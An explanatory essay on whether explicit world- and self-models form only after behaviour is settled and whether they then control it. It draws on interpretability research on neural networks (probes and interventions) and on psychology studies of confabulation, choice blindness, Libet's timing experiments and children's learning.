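# Whether explicit models of the self and the world arise only after behaviour is settled

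## The claim and how it can be tested

A world model is an internal structure, in a brain or a machine, that tracks the state of the surroundings or predicts how they will change, especially in response to action. A self-model does the same for a system's own body, abilities, states or tendencies. People, animals and machines often act competently before they have any explicit account of what they are doing. Some researchers think the explicit account comes last and only describes behaviour that something else produces. Others think explicit models come early and guide behaviour, or come late and then take control of it. Which view is right affects how we should expect advanced machines to arrive at theories of the world, meaning general, explicit accounts of why things happen that also work on questions they were not learned on.

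### Two claims in one

The view that explicit models come last makes a claim about timing, that explicit models appear only after behaviour has settled, and a claim about control, that those models do not drive decisions. The timing claim does not imply the control claim, because in quite ordinary cases a description written after the fact still has influence.

Whether a model drives behaviour also depends on which behaviour we ask about. Suppose a woman moves to a new town and learns the walk to work by habit. For months she has no map, on paper or in her head, until she draws one for a visiting friend. The map describes a route that habit already produced, and she doesn't need it on a normal morning. Then roadworks close a street on her route, and she uses the map to get to work by a street she has never walked down. The timing claim, that the model comes after the behaviour, is true of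 her map throughout. The control claim, that the model doesn't drive behaviour, is true only until the street closes.

"Late" has three meanings here. A model comes late in a decision if it forms after the choice it describes, late in learning if it forms after the learner has mastered the skill, and late in evolution if a lineage behaved well long before any of its members had such a model. The woman's map came late in learning but early in the decision on the day of the roadworks, because she looked at it before she turned. Only lateness in a decision bears directly on control, because a model that forms after a choice cannot have caused it, though it may well shape the next one.

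"Explicit" is ambiguous too. In the weaker sense, a model is explicit if the system has it as a separate item that it can consult for several purposes, and implicit if it is present only in how the system behaves. In the stronger sense, the system can also report the model in words. A model can be explicit in the weaker sense without being explicit in the stronger one. Yetman argues in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that the standard example of a mental representation is something subconscious, like a cognitive map, which its owner may be unable to introspect on. So if subjects in an experiment cannot describe what they are doing, that is evidence against a reportable model, but they may still have one they can consult.

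Crossing timing with control gives four possible findings, and the walk to work can illustrate each of them.

| | The model drives behaviour | The model does not drive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | A newcomer studies a street map and steers by it from the first day | A newcomer studies a street map, then just follows the crowd from the station |
| **Late** | A resident draws a map after months and uses it when a road closes | A resident draws a map after months and never looks at it again |

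A sceptic about explicit models expects them all to form after behaviour is settled and to have no effect on it afterwards. A model could also form before behaviour is settled and still have no effect on it. This possibility matters because researchers keep finding information inside neural networks that seems to have little effect on the networks' output.

### Craik's small-scale model

The psychologist Craik (1943) gave the classic statement of the opposing view in *The Nature of Explanation*. He hypothesised that thought predicts events in three steps. It translates an external process into symbols (words, numbers or patterns of nerve activity), reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an action or an expectation. In this way, an engineer can find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge.

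Craik used "model" to mean any physical system with the same "relation-structure" as the process it imitates. The model has to work the same way in the respects that matter, but it need not look similar. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations so that its output follows the height of the tide. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to a danger before it arrives. Because the model includes the organism's own actions, it is also a modest self-model.

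Craik saw that readers might take his mechanical account to make thought an "inactive halo" around brain processes, and he rejected that reading. He claimed that the model helps control behaviour and that, within a decision, the trial run comes before the act. The model need not come before the skill in learning or evolution, so a map drawn after months and used on the day of the roadworks is consistent with his claim. He offered all this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence scanty. AI researchers took up the idea early. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected it by the late 1980s, but neural networks brought it back, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts.

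### Neural networks in brief

Much of the newer evidence comes from artificial neural networks, because researchers can record and alter everything that happens inside them. A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Its weights are numbers that determine how strongly the units affect one another, and training adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's errors. Activations are the values the units compute when the network processes an input.

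In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it towards actions that bring more reward. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of text, which is a word or part of a word. It first learns from a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Developers often add a round of reinforcement learning, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how a second model, trained on human rankings, supplies the reward. Many language models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that this text is, for now, "the main window onto an AI's reasoning".

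A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. They might run thousands of sentences through a language model, record the activations, and train the probe to tell true sentences from false ones. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about truth.

An intervention changes the activations to test whether the output changes with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways to do this. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the output in some direction. Ablation removes the part of the activations that a probe reads. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the output moves towards the answer for the first input.

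### When a network contains a world model

The phrase "world model" has no single technical meaning. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), researchers in different fields report progress on "world models" while measuring different things. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model inside a neural network in a way that experimenters can check.

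Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera (call it α) turns the living room W into an image. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into activations, and the remaining part turns those into commands for the motors. Now take a much simpler description of the room, a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it, and let φ be the function that gives the correct floor plan for any state of the room. The network contains this world model if there is a simple function g that reads the floor plan off the activations:

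φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

In practice the equality holds approximately. The test depends mostly on g being "simple", which usually means linear, a weighted sum of activations. A complicated g could compute the floor plan itself, in which case we would learn very little about the network.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could extract it from the input. Finding geography inside a language model may show only that it was in the data, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough picture of it. The model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could extract it from the output, because otherwise the task more or less forced the network to represent it. (Others use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly in training.) The model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. Li and colleagues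 illustrate this with a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. The network produced negative text when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

Under this definition, whether a system has a world model depends on what is inside it, not on how well it performs. A program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a stored table has no world model in this sense. The definition also leaves out the effects of actions, which are central to *Agentic World Modeling*. In that paper, a world model predicts the next state from a given state and action. This is closer to Craik's idea, and theorists have proved, under certain assumptions, that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model of this kind.

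A causal world model does not have to be explicit, because it might feed only one kind of output. Yetman requires more of a model, saying that having a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, much as a printed map carries information about the printer's ink that nobody uses to navigate. Belinkov (2021) noted in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers in early work largely assumed the network uses what the probe finds.

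*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers and outputs their sum. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the sum of all three, and another holds the third number. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. The output copies the unit that holds 9 and gives the other two a weight of zero, so the network does not get its answer by adding 5 and 4, although one might infer that from the units' values. A probe can read the 5 perfectly, but replacing it with any other number would not change the output.

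Trained networks show the same gap. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recently opened one. A probe could recover the nesting depth fairly well, yet erasing the depth signal did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Cutting the single link that carries information from an opening bracket to its matching closing bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. Further interventions suggested that the network does use depth to help determine where this link points, and that the erasure missed this use because it was applied elsewhere in the network.

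In a full-sized language model, the gap between what a probe can decode and what drives behaviour is a matter of degree. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. The figure was 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

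Probes can also miss activations that affect a network's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects in images. They copied the middle-layer activations at one object's location from a run on a two-object image into a run on a one-object image. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes could barely decode the count at that location. In the final layers, probes decoded the count there with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations did not change the answer.

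A powerful probe may even learn the answer by itself, so researchers train the same probe on random labels and check that it does much worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses and confirming them by intervention.

### Four tests

Each of the tests below bears on a different part of the claim, and each can mislead when used alone.

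The timing test checks whether the explicit model appears before or after the behaviour. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to when an internal mechanism forms. Small networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) soon get their training examples right, stay near chance on new examples for a long time, and then improve sharply. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers worked out the finished network's method and then looked for it in saved earlier versions. The method had been developing gradually throughout the period when performance on new examples was near chance. Nearly all such evidence is retrospective, though, and order alone does not establish cause. A stronger test is to change when the mechanism forms and see whether the behaviour's timing changes too. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues altered the design of some small language models so that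 a circuit for continuing repeated sequences could form more easily. The models' ability to use earlier text then appeared sooner, and it appeared even in one-layer models, which otherwise never acquire it.

The most direct test of whether an explicit model controls behaviour is to change the model and see whether behaviour changes as the model's content predicts. If it does, the model probably has a causal role. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a failure of this test in a Gemma language model. A signal that showed whether an earlier gain or loss was already realised could be read from the network, but altering that signal did not reliably shift its choices about risk. Such negative results need caution because a network may hold the same information elsewhere. Positive results also need caution because changing the activations can disturb several things at once.

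Dissociation means finding a skill without the ability to report on it, or the reverse. A walker who reaches the office every day but cannot name one street along the route shows that the skill does not need a reportable model. A visitor who can recite the street names and still gets lost shows that being able to report is not enough to produce the skill. Neither case rules out a map that the person uses but cannot describe, and a failure to report may result from a badly worded question.

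The transfer test changes the task and checks whether the system still succeeds. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, but someone who understands multiplication can work it out. In a study that Yetman discusses, Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, against 13% when they scrambled the pairs. They then rotated the colour space, which made the individual pairs unfamiliar but preserved the relations between colours. The score was 36%, which memorised pairs cannot easily explain. Yetman regards success on new cases as strong evidence for an internal representation, but not proof.

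A model's failures can be as informative as its successes. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give directions in Manhattan, and its directions between any two points were nearly perfect. According to Quanta Magazine, its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets at random.

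## People who explain choices without knowing their causes

People can nearly always give a reason for a choice when asked. In ordinary life, it is hard to check whether that reason played any part in the choice, because nobody has independent knowledge of the true cause. In some patients, though, surgery has separated the part of the brain that controls speech from the part that makes the choice, and experimenters know what each part was shown.

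### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to stop seizures spreading in people with severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, so after the operation an experimenter can show a picture to only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere also mostly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left produces speech.

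The best-known patient is P.S., a right-handed boy whose surgeon cut his corpus callosum in January 1976. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) describe how they tested him. He sat about a metre from a screen and looked at a dot in the middle while they flashed words to one side of it for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for him to move his eyes.

In another test, which Gazzaniga recounts in the memoir *Michael S. Gazzaniga*, P.S. saw two pictures at once. A chicken claw went to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. He then had to choose matching pictures from an array in full view, and he correctly picked a chicken with his right hand and a snow shovel with his left. When the experimenters asked why, he said "Oh, that's simple", and explained that the claw went with the chicken and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". His left hemisphere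 produced this answer but had received no information about snow, so his reason for the chicken was true and his reason for the shovel was invented.

Another patient had some language in the right hemisphere. When researchers showed the command "laugh" to that hemisphere, the patient laughed and explained that the researchers came to test the patients every month, adding, "What a way to make a living!" A patient known as V.P. saw, with her right hemisphere only, a film in which one man pushed another off a balcony and threw a fire bomb on him. She said she had seen perhaps just a white flash, but she told an assistant that she was suddenly scared of Gazzaniga. These patients know about their surgery, but according to Gazzaniga they never offer it as the explanation.

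Michael Gazzaniga concluded that the brain contains many specialised systems that produce actions and moods outside awareness. Another system in the left hemisphere, which he called the "interpreter", monitors the results and builds an explanation from whatever information it has. If self-explanation generally works this way, then the self-model people report comes late in the decision and does not control the choice it describes.

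The claw test supports a weaker claim, because P.S. did choose the shovel for a reason, which was the snow. He might even have been able to report that reason without speaking. LeDoux and colleagues found that he could answer questions by arranging Scrabble letters when only his right hemisphere had received the key words. Asked this way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", although he said aloud that he would be a draftsman. V.P.'s right hemisphere became able to speak within two years, and she could then say why she was smiling when that hemisphere had received the command "smile". The surgery had removed the speaking system's access to the reason. An intact brain has that connection, so we need other evidence to know how often people without brain damage explain themselves in this way.

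Gazzaniga says in an article for the History News Network that researchers have repeated the observation dozens of times, in several patients besides P.S. The separation is sometimes less complete than textbooks suggest. *Split brain* (2017) describes two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum who could not compare objects across the two sides of their vision, but were not limited to using the left hand to respond to objects on the left. A later review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, *Split-Brain* (2020), concluded that the evidence is insufficient to settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two. The inference from the claw test doesn't depend on the answer, because it requires only that the information about snow did not reach speech.

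### Reasons drawn from general theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people with intact brains also lack direct access to the causes of their judgments. In one of their studies, they posed as consumer researchers in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* reports that, from left to right, they received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone said it had not.

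The position effect is uncertain, since a later replication had mixed results and studies with other goods have found a preference for the middle. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. Nisbett and Wilson had better evidence for their explanation of where such reports come from. They argue that people explain a choice by judging which causes are plausible, using general theories they share with those around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. People therefore find sheerness a more plausible reason for preferring a pair of stockings than its position on the right of a table.

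If participants rely on shared theories, outsiders who never made the judgment should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor. They varied five things, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, or had spilled coffee during the interview. The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such factors would influence their own ratings.

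The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Rating | Participants' reports and the true effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Participants knew almost nothing about what had shaped three of their ratings, and their mistakes closely matched the observers' mistakes. They were very accurate about what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose answers had a 0.98 correlation with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard for self-knowledge, under which a person's report must be both correct and more accurate than that of an outsider who has only a general description of the situation.

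That standard concerns how people know their reasons, not whether those reasons influenced them. On the second question, the intelligence ratings count against the more sweeping reading. The factors that participants cited were largely the ones that had affected their ratings, even if they picked them out by applying a theory, so people can form an explanation afterwards and still identify the real cause.

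### Explaining a choice one did not make

The studies of stockings and job applicants compare groups, so they cannot show that any particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

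Across 354 swapped trials, participants noticed the switch at once in only 46, or 13%. Including participants who claimed afterwards to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%. Participants did not detect more switches when the faces were quite dissimilar. They detected more when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then they immediately noticed no more than 27% of switches between dissimilar faces. The researchers call this effect choice blindness. When they described a hypothetical version of the experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have caught the switch.

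Participants' explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional on swapped trials as on ordinary ones. Sometimes participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so they must have invented that reason. At other times they cited a feature of the face they had really chosen, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face, so something of the original reason had survived the switch.

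Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading on which confabulation (sincere but invented explanation) is the norm and truthful reporting has to be demonstrated. The similarity of the two sets of reports is compatible with this reading but doesn't establish it, because accounts with different sources can sound alike. The experiment shows that people can sincerely justify a choice they never made, but it doesn't settle whether they knew their reasons for the choice they did make.

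Inattention does not fully explain why participants missed the switches. They may have cared little which photograph of a stranger they picked, and the researchers had no doubt that most would have spotted the switches immediately if the task had been to look for them. But in a computer version with eye-tracking, participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, and still detected only 37% of the switches. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jam changed from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* applied the method to investments and pensions, where more is at stake, although people in an experiment are still not committing their savings.

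### Brain activity before a felt intention

The experiments so far concern explanations that people give after acting. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked whether even the intention to act comes too late to start the action. His evidence was the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage at the scalp that can begin a second or more before a person moves unprompted.

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983), five students watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. They waited for one full turn, then flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, without planning when. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. The researchers recorded the students' brain activity and averaged it over 40 movements at a time. To estimate errors in reading the dial,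 they also had the students time a faint pulse on the skin, whose true time was known.

For movements that the students described as spontaneous, the brain signal began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the students reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before it, so the signal led the urge by about 350 milliseconds. In series where the students had done some planning, the signal led the urge by about 800 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

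Even on this interpretation, the intention precedes the movement, so it is not post-hoc. Libet thought the remaining time was enough for a person to stop the act, and he reported that people could call off a movement in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds before an agreed time. He limited the conscious will to permitting or preventing actions, though he did not rule out that it also triggers them.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, questioned whether the early signal reflects a decision at all. They modelled the activity that leads to movement as a quantity x that drifts, leaks and fluctuates. In each short time step Δt it changes by

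Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a steady input from the general instruction to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is a fresh random number, and c sets the size of the noise. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, a little below the threshold for movement. Noise makes x wander around that level, and a movement begins when x happens to cross the threshold.

Averaging then produces an apparent build-up. If we found every day on which a town's temperature first passed 30 °C and averaged the weeks before those days, the average would climb towards 30 °C, although no process had been building towards the hot day. Researchers compute the readiness potential in the same way. They line up recordings at the moment of movement and average backwards, so random fluctuations that ended in crossing the threshold appear as a smooth rise.

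Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to fit how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential (r² = 0.96). They also tested a new prediction by interrupting people at random with a click that meant "move now". If activity fluctuates constantly, the fastest responses should come when it is already near the threshold. As predicted, the voltage in the half second before the click was more negative ahead of fast responses than slow ones, although nobody could have known that a click was coming.

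If the model is right, the decision to move happens when neural activity crosses the threshold, roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement. Participants reported the urge at about that time, so the early signal is no longer evidence that the urge comes after the decision. The model also doesn't show that the urge causes the movement, and Schurger and colleagues left that question open.

The disagreement continues in 2026 but seems to have narrowed to what produces the slow rise. Technology Networks' *How the Brain Initiates Spontaneous Actions* reports that Schurger and the neuroscientist Uri Maoz dispute that the brain holds preconscious information about an action seconds in advance. However, some recordings show that brain activity becomes more uniform from trial to trial before a self-initiated action than before a cued one. The accumulator model can reproduce this if its noise also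 shrinks before the action, but that would itself be a kind of preparation. Either way, Libet's timings alone no longer support the claim that the brain has decided before the person intends anything.

### Whether stated reasons and plans change what people do

Libet's task is poorly suited to studying the influence of reasons, because he asked participants to move without one and gave them no grounds for preferring one moment over another. Yet an explicit plan governed most of what they did. They knew which movement to make, they waited for the spot to complete a turn, and if they blinked they were supposed to wait for another turn. In the accumulator model, the instruction to move supplies the steady push I, and the noise determines only the exact moment of movement.

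A similar objection applies less well to Nisbett and Wilson. They admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about the causes. But most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, many that they expected to have no effect mattered, and participants were still almost always wrong. So hidden causes seem to be common in everyday judgments, though they needn't be the only causes, and many of the effects were modest. For instance, memorising the word pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make people more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the cue raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Someone who said "My mother uses Tide" may have been citing a real cause and missing another.

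The more direct test is to change what people say or believe about themselves and see whether their later behaviour changes. Research on implementation intentions, which are specific plans of the form "if I finish breakfast, then I will take my pill", does this. In a typical experiment, everyone has the same goal, and a randomly chosen half also state when and where they will act on it. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and others have found in many such experiments that people who make the specific plan are more likely to follow through. Because the groups are chosen at random, the difference is good evidence that the plan affects the action. But these experiments test plans made in advance, and a plan can work even if the person later misreports why they acted.

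False information about oneself can also change behaviour. In a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, people with a fear of snakes heard sounds they believed were their own heartbeat. The beat quickened when a slide warned of an electric shock, but stayed steady when they saw snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless. Valins and Ray thought the participants had inferred that they were less afraid than they had believed. But when the researchers asked how frightened of snakes they were, their answers showed no sign of this. If a changed self-model led them to go closer to the snake, they apparently could not report it.

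Choice blindness is closer to a case of explanation after the fact. Johansson and colleagues mention a follow-up in which people chose repeatedly, and receiving the wrong photograph shifted their later preferences. A person might reject a face, explain why she liked it when handed its photograph, and then be more likely to choose it next time. If the explanation contributed to the shift, it came after the first choice but helped cause the second. The shift alone does not establish this, since being handed the photograph as her own choice might have been enough.

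## Learners who succeed before they can say how

People usually explain a single choice within seconds of making it, but a learner has weeks or years to form an explanation of a skill and may have none for much of that time. Most adults who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they keep it upright. If the learner does form an explanation later, it may only describe the skill, or it may start to change what the learner does.

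### Redescribing a skill that already works

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought that children often succeed at a task before they understand how they do it. She called the process that leads from success to understanding representational redescription. A child begins with a procedure that gets the right result but runs only as a whole. For example, a girl who knows the alphabet as a song can recite it, but she has to sing from the beginning to find out which letter follows M. Later she re-encodes what she knows in a form whose parts she can use separately, so she can start from any letter or find a word in a dictionary. Later still, she can think about the order consciously and describe it in words.

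Spensley (1995), in *Representational redescription and the development of cognitive flexibility*, explains Karmiloff-Smith's view that children redescribe a method because it has become stable and successful, rather than because it has failed. On her theory, explicit knowledge therefore comes late in learning. Redescription then makes the knowledge available for tasks that the original procedure could not handle.

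### A theory that makes children worse

Karmiloff-Smith's best-known evidence comes from a 1974 experiment with Inhelder, described in *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*. They asked 44 children in Geneva, aged from about four and a half to nine and a half, to balance blocks across a metal bar one centimetre wide. Some blocks had evenly spread weight and balanced at the middle. Others had a smaller block glued to one end, so a child could see which side was heavier. A third type looked even but had metal hidden inside one end. About a year later, they tested 23 of the children again.

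Five toddlers also played with the blocks. They put a block on the bar at any point, let go and watched it fall. The three oldest learned to press down hard above the point of contact, as if nailing the block to the bar. Many of the four- to six-year-olds began the same way, but within a single session they went on to try each block lengthwise, widthwise and on end. Some kept exploring a block even after they had balanced it.

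Karmiloff-Smith later sorted the children's behaviour into three levels, which Spensley summarises. The youngest children balanced every type of block by sliding it along the bar and feeling which way it tipped. Children of around six centred every block on the bar. When a weighted block fell, they centred it again, and after several failures they declared it impossible to balance. They did this even when the experimenter left an identical block balanced in front of them. Older children also started by centring the block, but they adjusted it when it tipped and used what they had learned on the next block of the same type.

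When the six-year-olds closed their eyes, they went back to feeling for the balance point and succeeded. So they still had the skill, but their belief that things balance in the middle overrode it whenever they could see where the middle was. Here the model forms after the first successes, then guides behaviour, and at first makes performance worse.

It is less clear whether the belief counts as explicit. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder called it a "theory-in-action", an idea that an observer infers from what the child does and that the child may never state. They suggested that a child can see a block balancing off-centre as a success if the child only wants it to stay up, or as evidence against the belief if the child believes that blocks balance in the middle.

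Later experiments support this interpretation. In *Children balance theories and evidence in exploration, explanation, and learning*, Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues asked six- and seven-year-olds to balance lopsided blocks, and took hold of each block before the child could see whether it would stay up. This let them separate children who aimed for the middle from children who took weight into account. They set aside 35 children who did not clearly do either. They then showed each child a lopsided block that a hidden magnet kept balanced at either its middle or its true balance point, and let the child play with the block or with a new toy.

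Children who thought the block should balance at its middle explored it more when it rested at its true balance point, while children who understood weight explored it more when it rested at the middle. Both groups preferred the new toy when the block behaved as they expected, and four- and five-year-olds with no theory of balance also preferred the toy. The researchers could not assign theories to children at random, but general curiosity cannot easily explain why the two groups reacted in opposite ways to the same block. In follow-up experiments, the children cited the magnet as an explanation mainly when the block contradicted their theory. When there was no magnet to explain the result, they changed their predictions.

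So the theory affects where a child puts a block, what she investigates and how she explains a surprise. That makes it explicit in the weaker sense, whether or not she can put it into words.

The evidence that children master the task before they form the theory is much weaker. Spensley points out that neither the 1974 paper nor Karmiloff-Smith's later account gives any counts. She repeated part of the experiment with 30 English children, and the table gives the percentage of each age group that balanced each of four blocks.

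| Age | Even weight | Slightly uneven (hidden) | Visibly uneven | Very uneven (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The five-year-olds did worse than the four-year-olds, as Karmiloff-Smith's account predicts, though the dip came about a year earlier than in Geneva. But only one of the five four-year-olds could balance all four blocks, and all of them already tended to start near the middle. They also took longer when the balance point was further from the middle, which we would not expect if they were placing blocks at random and feeling for the balance. Spensley admits her experiment had serious flaws. The groups were tiny, she changed the procedure between ages, younger children used a wider bar, and the five-year-olds gave up more easily.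 I put most weight on the rigid behaviour that she, too, saw in some five-year-olds. It suggests that a child's theory can get in the way, but also that it may form while the skill is only half learned, and perhaps not in every child.

Spensley found a similar problem with Karmiloff-Smith's claim that early skills run as fixed routines. Karmiloff-Smith had asked children to draw a man that does not exist. Five-year-olds changed the shape of a part or left one out, but rarely inserted anything new, and she concluded that they could not interrupt their routine for drawing a man. Spensley told 15 children exactly what sort of change to make, such as giving the man too many of something, and only one child failed any of the tasks. Ten other children took about as long to copy a man with a hat and bow tie (an average of 98.9 seconds) as a man with two heads (99.7 seconds), although only the second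 should have required them to interrupt the routine. Karmiloff-Smith accepted that drawing was a poor test, because the marks already on the paper show a child where to resume. But if young children can already inspect and adjust a skill as they use it, there is less for redescription to explain.

### A shortcut that children use before they report it

In the block studies, researchers had to infer the child's theory from the child's actions. Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern published an experiment in 1998 that let them compare what children did with what they said on every problem. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes it. They gave German second graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 and then subtract it, or can notice that the fives cancel and answer 18.

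After each problem, Siegler and Stern asked the child how she had solved it. Second graders cannot add and subtract such numbers within four seconds, so if a child answered that quickly, showed no sign of calculating and still said she had calculated, the researchers concluded that she had used the shortcut unconsciously.

Eight of the 39 children used the shortcut in the first session, so the researchers followed the other 31 through seven more weekly sessions. Almost 90% of them used the shortcut before they first reported it. The average solution time was 12 seconds on the three problems before a child's first unreported use and under 3 seconds on that first use. The four-second rule guarantees the short time but not the long times before it, so the change does seem to have been abrupt. Within five problems of the unreported discovery, 80% of the children could report the shortcut, so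 they had not simply lacked the words.

Some children may have known about the shortcut and kept quiet, because arithmetic lessons usually reward calculation. Siegler and Stern's method cannot fully exclude this, but one of their findings makes it less likely to be the full explanation. They supposed that a strategy gains strength with use and begins to guide answers before it is strong enough to report. From this they correctly predicted that children who received only cancelling problems in four of the sessions would discover the shortcut sooner, and report it after a smaller gap, than children who received a mixture. The first group also used the shortcut more often on new problems where it gave the wrong answer, such as A + B + B.

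Being able to report the shortcut seems to have made little difference. Children who received only cancelling problems were already using it without reporting it on 80% of the three problems just before their first reported use. Reporting the shortcut also didn't prevent them from forgetting it. At the start of the next session, a week later, fewer than 35% of these children used it on any of the first four problems, although more than 90% were using it again by the end.

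A computer model that Siegler built with Roberto Araya reproduces this pattern. The model chooses between strategies largely by how quickly and accurately each has worked before. It can report a strategy only once the number of uses multiplied by the average duration passes a threshold. Because the shortcut is so quick, the model has to use it several times to pass that threshold. In 81% of 50 simulated runs, the model used the shortcut without being able to report it. As Siegler describes it, reportability plays no part in the model's choices, so the sceptic's view that the report comes late and has no influence is enough to explain the main findings here. The centre theory is different because it changed what children did.

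### What card players know

Siegler and Stern's conclusion depends on whether the child's report accurately measures what she knows. A dispute about a card game shows that a weak question can easily make people seem to gain knowledge later than they did.

In the Iowa gambling task, a player picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card in two of the decks wins $100 of play money, and every card in the other two wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. On average, a player loses $25 per card from the $100 decks and gains $25 per card from the $50 decks. Players do not know this beforehand. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that healthy players began to favour the better decks before they knew which ones they were. The players' skin also conducted electricity slightly better, a sign of arousal, just before they picked from a bad deck. Bechara and colleagues proposed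 that such bodily signals, which they called somatic markers, guide the choice before conscious knowledge does.

To measure knowledge, they had stopped the game after 20 cards and then every 10 cards, and asked players to say everything they knew about it and how they felt. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, objected that people often leave things out when answering such open questions, perhaps because they are unsure of them. They ran the game with 20 students and asked specific questions at the same points. Students rated each deck, estimated what it paid on average, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one.

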